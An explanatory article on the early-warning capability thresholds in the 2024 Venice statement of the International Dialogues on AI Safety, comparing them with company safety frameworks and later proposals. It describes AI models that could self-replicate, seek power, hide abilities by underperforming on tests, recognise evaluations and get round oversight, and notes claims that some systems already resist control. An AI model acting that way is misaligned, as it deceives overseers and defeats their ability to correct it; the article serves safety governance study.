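# Early-warning capability thresholds in the Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

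## The Venice statement and the red lines it was meant to protect

An early-warning threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, which shows that an artificial intelligence (AI) model may cross, or is close to crossing, a "red line", meaning something no AI system should ever do. Chinese and Western scientists proposed such thresholds in Venice in September 2024, at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). If a model passed one, its developer would have to give stricter proof that it was safe before training it further or releasing it. The scientists had agreed on five red lines at the previous dialogue, in Beijing that March.

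### The dialogues and their standing

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was then dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). More than twenty scientists and governance experts joined them at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and some of these signed a joint statement, as Tsinghua AIR reported. They were concerned about two kinds of danger that recur in all the later statements. People may misuse AI, for instance to build weapons, and future systems may escape human control. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from CHAI,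 Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes both warnings.

The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation, runs the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs. Most participants are academics, but employees of AI companies and people from think tanks and public bodies also attend.

Their statements are not binding on governments, companies or anyone else. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counts the first two among "Track 2" initiatives in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Track 2 is the diplomats' term for unofficial talks among experts, which run alongside the official "Track 1" negotiations and sometimes influence them. The agency credits these initiatives with informing official talks.

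### Five red lines and their qualifiers

The second dialogue, co-hosted by the Beijing Academy of AI, took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part. The scientists set out their red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and called the list non-exhaustive, to leave room for later additions. Each line contains limiting words that greatly affect what it covers.

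The first red line on the list is autonomous replication or improvement. A system crosses it if it can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists included both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Read literally, the wording requires both approval and assistance, so a system that copied itself with permission but without help would still cross the line.

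The scientists' red line on power seeking rules out actions that "unduly" increase an AI system's power and influence. An AI agent that rents an extra server because its user asked for one would presumably be allowed. The scientists did not specify who decides what is undue.

The red line on weapon development forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. It does not cover minor help of the kind a textbook gives.

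Under the red line on cyberattacks, no system should be able to "autonomously" carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Because of the word "autonomously", a model that coaches a human hacker through every step does not cross this line, however large the damage.

The last red line, against deception, protects the other four. Under it, no system should be able to "consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able it is to cross the others, so one successful lie would not breach it.

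The five red lines prohibit different kinds of things. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a system that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack has crossed the line even if it never does. The power-seeking line concerns what a system does, and the weapons line mostly concerns how much a system adds to what people can do. These differences matter for any early-warning scheme, because a test of ability fits the first three lines much better than it fits power seeking.

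The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that they could see the most advanced AI within their borders and have some means of halting its spread. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, by "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the Safe AI Forum, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials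 responded with enthusiasm.

### What Beijing left open

A developer cannot tell from a ban on an outcome when to start acting. Under the red line on cyberattacks, for example, a company's new model would be permitted if it could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, but failed when it had to chain the steps together without help. Its successor, trained some months later with more computing power, may cross the line before anyone has tested it. If the company has by then published the successor's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall it.

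The Beijing signatories had seen part of this difficulty. They wanted ways to test for the red lines to be ready before there was any meaningful risk of crossing them, and they mentioned capability thresholds for registration. But they didn't tie those thresholds to particular red lines. Reaching a threshold would put a model on a government's register without increasing the burden of proof on its developer.

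### Three proposals from Venice

The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted the third dialogue in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. It focused on how to enforce the red lines, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The first day included sessions on early-warning thresholds, verification, and the national AI safety institutes that several governments had recently founded. On the second day, the scientists presented their text to a group of policymakers. Zhang said in the announcement that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for their own policies and regulations. He gave no example, and as a convener of the dialogues he is not a neutral judge of their influence.

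IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. The first is for emergency preparedness agreements, in which national AI safety authorities would commit to model registration, incident reporting, "tripwires" and contingency plans. The second is for a Safety Assurance Framework, which would require developers of the most advanced AI to demonstrate to their own country's authority that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The third is for independent research into verification techniques that a state could use to check what a developer or another state claims about a model's safety.

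The early-warning thresholds are part of the Safety Assurance Framework. They separate models that need only limited testing from those that need more rigorous assurance. The burden of proof therefore increases before a model reaches a red line, a step the Beijing statement lacked.

The thresholds would not work well alone. Without verification, a foreign government would have to take a company's word that its model had stayed below the threshold. Somebody would also have to keep the national frameworks roughly consistent. The scientists gave that job to an international body under the preparedness agreements. It would bring the national authorities together and might later use verification methods to enforce each country's version of the framework, again using market access as leverage.

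They also set an order for building the institutions. Each state would first set up a domestic authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would then write a joint contingency plan. In the longer term, states would build an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. States were to prepare regardless of how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive, so people with very different forecasts could sign the same text.

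Judging by the affiliations IDAIS gives, the signatories came from a wide range of backgrounds. Those from China included Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Those from the West included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Two signatories worked for companies that build large models: Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic in San Francisco. The signatories with the clearest links to government were from Singapore, where Ong Chen Hui worked for the media and technology regulator and Kwok-Yan Lam headed the AI safety institute. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. The affiliations include no US or Chinese ministry, and neither OpenAI nor Google, so the list lacked the states and most of the companies that would have to carry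 out the plan.

### Two wordings

The statement circulated in two versions. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, printed the three proposals at length in *Noema*, the magazine he edits. In his text, a developer whose model is advanced enough must submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) showing "a low probability of harm" in a transparent and explainable way. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policy documents, instead describes the safety case as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe.

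The second wording is the official one. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reposted the organisers' announcement on 18 September 2024 in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), with the English original and the official Chinese translation. The English matches AGORA's copy, and the Chinese also refers to quantifying safety in a way that can convince scientists. Gardels may have worked from an earlier draft. In his text, research funds grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development, while the official text has only "a significant fraction". One third is the share that the scientists, in Beijing, had asked developers and governments to spend on safety.

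The two sentences set different tests. One requires a low probability of harm, which depends on the system and its surroundings and which a regulator could in principle quantify. The other, the official wording, requires the developer to produce numbers, but passing depends on the agreement of experts, and the scientists did not say which experts or how many. Neither version gives a figure for acceptable risk.

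The English text does not define "tripwires". The Chinese translation renders the term as "early-warning trigger points" (预警触发点), using the same word for early warning that it uses for the thresholds (预警阈值). A Chinese reader will therefore connect the two ideas, which the English text puts in separate proposals without stating a link.

### After Venice

The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 to discuss deception by AI systems. As in earlier statements, the signatories wanted safety assurance from developers, with testing and with monitoring before and after release, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They added a call for research into systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems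 already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and its chief executive was one of the signatories.

The red lines also changed between Beijing and Shanghai. Three of the Beijing lines banned abilities, but in Shanghai the scientists asked for "global verifiable red lines" on actions that AI must never take. Concordia AI describes these lines as behavioural. An outsider can probably check an act more easily than a hidden ability, which would explain the word "verifiable". However, a forbidden act comes after the ability to commit it, so red lines on actions make an earlier warning even more necessary. Neither the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement nor Concordia AI's mentions early-warning thresholds.

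Two months later, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations backed a wider appeal, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

Scientists proposed thresholds again at the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This time the scientists addressed only misuse in two fields, cyberattacks and biology. They expected people with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and wrote that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They proposed that governments and developers together set thresholds of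 cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. The delay would give defenders time to repair the flaws a model can find, and it matters most for models with published weights, since nobody can undo such a release.

The London version is firmer than the Venice one in one way: the scientists wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", whereas in Venice they presented their thresholds as building on companies' voluntary commitments. It is also narrower. The London thresholds cover only cyber capability; for biology, the scientists suggested tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels. The thresholds also hold back only a model's release, whereas in Venice the scientists wanted states to be able to stop further training as well.

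In October 2026 a much larger group called for an international body, according to the headline of Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The scientists had not said in either Venice or London what level of capability any threshold should be set at.

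## What an early-warning threshold is

The IDAIS scientists in Venice defined early-warning thresholds as levels of capability indicating that a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". This definition covers two situations. In the first, testers cannot tell whether the model is already able to cross a red line. For example, a model that completes most steps of a serious cyberattack in a laboratory might complete the rest with better software around it, and the scientists warned that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model. In the second, testers are confident that the model falls short, but by so little that its successor may cross the line.

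Uncertainty about a present model calls for more and better tests of that model, while nearness to the line calls for safeguards that are ready before the next one. The scientists wanted one threshold to serve for both, so it has to sit below the red line by a margin for error plus a margin for growth. Let R be the test score at which a model could cross the red line, e the largest likely error in the test, and g the most that models are likely to gain before anyone tests again. The threshold T should then satisfy

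T ≤ R − e − g

As an example with invented numbers, if R is 80 points, e is 5 and g is 15, the threshold should be 60 or lower. It should be lower still if the test is worse or progress is faster. The scientists gave no such formula, and there is no agreed value of R for any of the Beijing red lines.

### Red lines, risk, computing power and tripwires

A developer may pass an early-warning threshold, but the scientists would then want stricter proof of safety. They would treat a model that crossed a red line as forbidden. People should move a threshold whenever tests improve or progress speeds up, but they would move a red line only if they changed their minds about what is intolerable.

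Safety engineers in the nuclear industry usually work with risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Some lawmakers now do the same for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that California's SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In one method they review, analysts combine how often someone attempts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers try ten times a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% triples that figure. If the targets then repair their software and the rate returns to 1%, the risk falls to its earlier level, even though the model's capabilities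 haven't changed.

Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. A capability threshold is easier to apply before release, since the developer needs only the model and a test, but no one can tell from the score alone how much harm to expect.

Limits on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) are simpler still, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The Beijing signatories had accepted either compute or capability for their register of models, but in Venice the scientists chose capability for the early-warning thresholds. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount.

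The "tripwires" in the preparedness agreements are undefined, but in ordinary use a tripwire is a condition that sets off a planned response. That condition could be a capability level or an event, such as the theft of a model's weights.

### Company policies before and after Venice

The scientists wrote that their approach "builds on and harmonizes" companies' voluntary commitments, such as responsible scaling policies. "Responsible scaling policy" is Anthropic's name for its frontier safety policy, a published plan that links capability levels to safeguards. Such plans were already common in September 2024. Sixteen developers had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that May, and in the same month Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, with "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.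 The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) required tests of how close a model was to each level.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026. The company starts with scenarios of severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause one. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level. The company then runs "early warning evaluations", which test for the dangerous abilities in the scenario. It tries to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power during the tests, because outsiders might do the same. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

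The alert threshold closely matches the second half of the Venice definition, and it allows for the growth represented by g in the formula above. Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached a critical level if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to a level the company finds acceptable, so the critical level is not a red line. It is more like the Venice early-warning threshold, beyond which the developer must make a safety case.

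In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post updated to cover the change, presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. They are easy to confuse with alert thresholds because both lie below the critical levels. A model at an alert threshold is close to enabling severe harm, while one at a tracked level may already enable a smaller harm and may be far from enabling a severe one.

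A member of GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but complained that Google DeepMind does not explain what separates significant from severe harm in practice. When a company has not defined its own terms, it is hard to harmonise its policy with another's, because someone has to decide which levels match. "Harmonizes" describes an aim, since the scientists did not attempt this matching in Venice. Over a year later, in November 2025, a research agenda called *AI Red Lines* still listed a merged framework for the major labs as a project to take up.

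There is also no documented evidence that the later company levels derive from the Venice statement. Google DeepMind's list of documents that informed its framework includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies but not the Venice statement.

### Indicators for the five red lines

The scientists did not choose which abilities to measure for each red line. The indicators below are illustrations, and some draw on Google DeepMind's levels.

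A threshold suits weapon development because a model can help someone to varying degrees. An evaluator could give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, one group with the model and one without, and compare how many succeed. The threshold would be a gap clearly above zero but smaller than the "substantial" increase in the red line. Google DeepMind similarly compares against a world without generative AI, but defines its critical level by the extra harm expected from attackers with low to medium resources. That level is partly a risk threshold, so someone has to model the attackers to interpret a test score. The red line also forbids violations of the weapons conventions, and whether something violates them is a legal question that can't be settled with a capability score.

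For cyberattacks, an evaluator could count how many consecutive stages a model completes alone against a practice network, from finding a way in to causing damage. A model that completes six of ten stages is closer to the line than one that stops after two. Google DeepMind's cyber level would be a poor substitute for this count because it concerns "uplift", meaning help to attackers, while the Beijing line covers only attacks that a system carries out by itself.

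The red line on autonomous replication or improvement needs two indicators. For replication, evaluators could measure how much of the copying process a model completes without help, from renting a server to moving its weights there and starting the copy. For improvement, they could use the share of AI research that AI performs, one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A high share suggests that human assistance is shrinking, but it does not prove that a model has crossed the red line, since people may still approve every step.

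Google DeepMind's lower level for AI research would make a bad early warning, because a model reaches that level only after people have used the model to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. The higher level, at which a model can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost, is at least an ability that testers can look for in advance.

A capability level can provide only part of the early warning for power seeking. A test may show that a model can obtain passwords or computing power beyond what its task needs without an overseer noticing. But the red line forbids actually doing this, and a test of ability cannot show whether the model would. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it is good enough at understanding its surroundings and getting around basic oversight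 that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. The company may then also consider whether the model has any tendency to misbehave. The GovAI author finds the definition vague and does not see which tests would establish whether a model meets it. Still, it seems right to measure both ability, to decide when to start watching a model closely, and behaviour, to judge whether it is heading for the red line.

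A model that can deceive its evaluators can also hide that ability from them, so a low score on a deception test may mean either that the model cannot deceive or that it deceives well. Evaluators would therefore have to look for components of deception, such as the ability to recognise a test or a tendency to score lower when a high score would bring restrictions. They would also have good reason to set this threshold low, because once a model crosses it, its results for the other four lines are less reliable.

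### Yellow lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against a scheme much like the one from Venice. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI places a "yellow line", an early-warning indicator, below each red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses these lines to divide models into three zones. Developers may deploy green-zone models routinely, with continuous monitoring. For yellow-zone models, they must strengthen safeguards and control deployment. For red-zone models, they must suspend development, deployment or both until they have dealt with the risk.

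The researchers derive a yellow line from a threat scenario, which specifies the deployment setting, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. The line therefore depends on more than the model's capability. The same model could be on different sides of it in different settings, which the Venice definition does not allow for.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found that none crossed a red line. They finished testing on 10 July 2025.

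| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to follow the developer's | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying weights and software to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
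| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and refusal to share it | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

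The biology and chemistry result is an example of the uncertainty in the Venice definition. The researchers could not establish that most models were below the yellow line, and wrote that they would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to claim more. Under the Venice wording, a model that "may" cross a red line has already passed the early-warning threshold, so a regulator following the text closely would ask for stricter proof now rather than wait for a clear result.

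The good result for AI research is less reassuring than it looks because the test checked for hidden goals, and a model able to improve itself could still pass. The researchers assigned no zone for collusion because they could not assess the risk from a model's capabilities alone. Any threshold based on testing one model at a time will have the same limitation.

In version 1.5, which appeared in February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The new summary table lacks the first version's column for risk zones, and neither the abstract nor the introduction places any model in a zone. Readers of these parts learn that recent reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones, but not whether any came closer to a red line. The researchers updated only five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and chemistry, where the earlier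 result was least certain.

The researchers extended the cyber test that best fits the Beijing red line. Both versions test hacking puzzles separately from attacks that a model carries out alone. In version 1.5, they added 17 complex scenarios to the attack test, which now uses 32 practice environments.

### Perplexity as a single measure

All these schemes need a separate test for each danger. OpenAI has proposed a more general measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This resembles the Venice plan, but Altman and Brockman addressed the AI labs, whereas the scientists had wanted states to set the requirements. Constantin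 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. The limits could also loosen as safety methods improved. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, took this to mean that there were no limits.

They favoured perplexity, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next in a text. Researchers take the probability p that it gave to the token that did come next, and average −ln p over a long text. The result is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values mean better prediction. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems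 at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, as if the models had gone from choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 2.1.

One advantage of a limit on perplexity is that it would capture efficiency gains that a limit on compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

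Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability, but a threshold based on loss would have treated them the same because their losses are nearly equal, at about 0.904.

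Kaplan also expected that a limit on loss would lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each lab measures it on its own private code.

The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious for an early-warning threshold, because a model could come much closer to a red line without any change in its loss. A score for predicting code also doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Loss takes little compute to measure, so regulators might still use it as a first screen to decide when a model needs the specific tests, if outside evaluators measured it on the same text for every company.

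## What crossing a threshold would require of developers and states

Under the IDAIS plan, each early-warning threshold would divide models into two tiers. A model below the threshold would need "only limited testing and evaluation". For a model above it, the developer would have to provide a high-confidence safety case. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model and run automatic checks that can shut it down.

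### Must, should and could

The Venice statement words the duty of developers more strongly than that of states. Frontier developers "must" demonstrate to their own country's authority that their systems will not cross red lines. States "should mandate" regular testing for concerning capabilities and independent audits before deployment. Auditors would need enough access to a company's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. The statement does not limit the tests or audits to models above a threshold, so even "limited testing" seems to include an audit.

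The verb is weaker at the next step, where states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case for models above the threshold. A country could therefore follow the plan exactly and still have nobody with the power to reject a safety case. The wording looks deliberate, because Gardels's version uses the same two verbs even though other sentences differ. A summary by IT-Online, a South African technology news site, says that authorities "should require" developers to present safety cases. On that reading, every state would ask for the safety case, and only the approval would be optional.

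The scientists also gave two different times for the safety case. In their outline of the framework, a developer makes it before deploying a model. In the fuller section, the experts' approval comes "prior to further training or deployment". Suppose a company finds that a half-trained model has passed the threshold for cyberattacks. Under the first wording, the company could finish training the model and use it on its own computers without making a safety case until it wanted to deploy the model. Under the second, it might have to stop training and wait for the experts' approval. It would also have to test during training to know whether the model had passed the threshold. The scientists asked for "regular" tests but did not say how often.

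### What a safety case contains

Engineers write safety cases in other fields where failures kill people. They start with a claim about a system in a particular setting, break it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. They list the assumptions the argument depends on.

For a model that people use through a company's website, the main claim might be that it will not enable a novice to make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that filters block the dangerous answers and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filters. The main claim would depend on both points. Testers trying to break the filters would provide evidence for the first, and a security review would provide evidence for the second.

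The scientists wanted safety cases for the most advanced systems to cover how the company is run, including its incentives and lines of accountability, as well as the quantitative analysis. A company under pressure to release might otherwise weaken a safeguard that its safety case relies on. The scientists also suggested that engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do.

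Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. In the part on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, Anthropic makes its argument through eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its analysis of the threats is sufficient. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, such as if models recognise tests more often than it believes. It words its main claims as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", so a reader can follow the argument but cannot calculate the total risk.

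In Venice the scientists wrote that testing gives too coarse a picture of a model to guarantee safety. Some simple statistics, which are not in their text, show part of the reason. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still fail about 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. This estimate assumes that the test questions resemble those of real users, but an attacker looks for unusual questions that make the model fail. A safety case therefore needs a reason beyond test results to expect safety, such as a barrier that prevents harm even if the model misbehaves. It is an open question whether developers can provide such reasons with high confidence.

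### Duties after release

The scientists thought even a good safety case would not be enough, because AI systems will interact with people and with each other in ways that are hard to predict. They proposed continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where organisations build AI into critical systems.

The run-time checks would verify that the assumptions of the safety case still hold. If the case assumed that a model had no internet access, for example, a program could watch for a connection and shut the model down if it found one. These checks work only while the developer controls the computers running the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the checks, so the developer would have to show that the model is safe without them. The scientists did not discuss models with published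 weights.

### What the scientists left unsaid

The scientists wrote that "we should set early-warning thresholds" but did not explain whether "we" meant scientists, companies, states or the proposed international body. They also did not say who could change a threshold later, or who would choose and pay the experts. These gaps matter because a developer has reason to want a high threshold and lenient reviewers.

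The largest gap is what a developer must do if experts reject its safety case. Presumably it may not deploy the model, but the scientists left open whether it may keep using the model internally or try again with a better argument, and whether it must delete the weights. They also left open what should happen to an older model, already public, that turns out to have nearly the same abilities. Participants in the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris were still asking what anyone should do once a model crosses a threshold, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

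### Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic went through several of the Venice steps in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had already set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying one. A model that reaches the threshold needs the company's "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model also needs them if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below the threshold. This rule is very close to the Venice definition, which also covers models that are only possibly dangerous.

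Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, was far enough below the threshold not to need the stricter protections. But it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, so Anthropic began preparing the protections in advance, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Claude Opus 4 then did better on tests about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic activated the protections before it had finished assessing the model. Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, had improved less and did not come near the threshold.

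The protections included separate AI models that checked questions and answers in real time and blocked help with biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to report "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To guard the weights, it limited how fast data could leave its computers. Because the weights are very large files, stealing them at that speed would take a long time, and the security systems could detect and block the transfer.

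A threshold existed in advance, outsiders took part in the testing, and stricter safeguards were in place at release. Anthropic also published an argument that the safeguards met its standard. But the company had written the standard, judged the evidence itself and reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests were reassuring. No law required independent experts or a state authority to approve the release.

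By September 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), but Anthropic still made the decision about the thresholds itself.

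Anthropic has also changed its rules over time. In its August *Risk Report*, it recorded an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In the same month, it cut the number of biology requests blocked on another model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The aim was to stop blocking legitimate work, and virology and toxicology remained off limits. The change may have been sensible, but if independent experts had approved a safety case that relied on the old filters, they would have had good reason to review it again.

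The monitoring has had at least one visible result. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

### Tripwires and emergency preparedness

A safety case can be wrong, and a developer can skip the tests or hide a model. The scientists proposed the emergency preparedness agreements partly to deal with such failures. Authorities would use registration to learn which models exist and the thresholds to identify those that need a safety case. If a model still caused harm, incident reports would alert other authorities, who would already have agreed on a contingency plan.

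Incident reports could also improve the thresholds. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats incident monitoring as a source of evidence for refining and enforcing red lines. For instance, if a model below a threshold contributed to a serious attack, the authorities would learn that the threshold was too high.

The scientists never specified whether a tripwire is the same as an early-warning threshold. If it is, a model that passes a threshold in a company's laboratory triggers duties between states as well as the duty to make a safety case. The Chinese translation supports this reading, since it uses the same word for early warning in both terms. Slashdot's *AI pioneers call for protections against catastrophic risks*, a summary of a press report, also describes national authorities jointly defining "red flags" such as the ability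 to self-replicate. That is weak support, though, because self-replication is itself a red line, and an early warning should come before a red line is reached.

A tripwire could also be an emergency alarm that would go off when a model's weights are stolen or a model escapes its developer's control, prompting the authorities to carry out the contingency plan. The English text fits this second reading a little better, because it lists tripwires next to incident reporting and contingency plans and puts the thresholds in a different proposal. Foreign governments might hear of a dangerous model while it was still in the laboratory under the first reading, but perhaps only after something had gone wrong under the second.

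### The international body

The scientists wanted an international body to ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures: registration, disclosure and tripwires. The body would also help national authorities develop and audit their rules.

Access to markets would be the strongest tool for enforcing the Safety Assurance Framework. If a country let its companies ignore the thresholds, other countries could bar those companies from selling AI services to them. A company that earns much of its money abroad would therefore want its government to comply. The threat of losing foreign sales would have little effect on military models or models that companies release as free downloads.

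States would also work towards mutual recognition, so that one authority could accept a safety case that another had already examined. This would save companies from making the same case in every country, but it requires comparable national thresholds. Otherwise a company could take its model to whichever country had the most lenient threshold.

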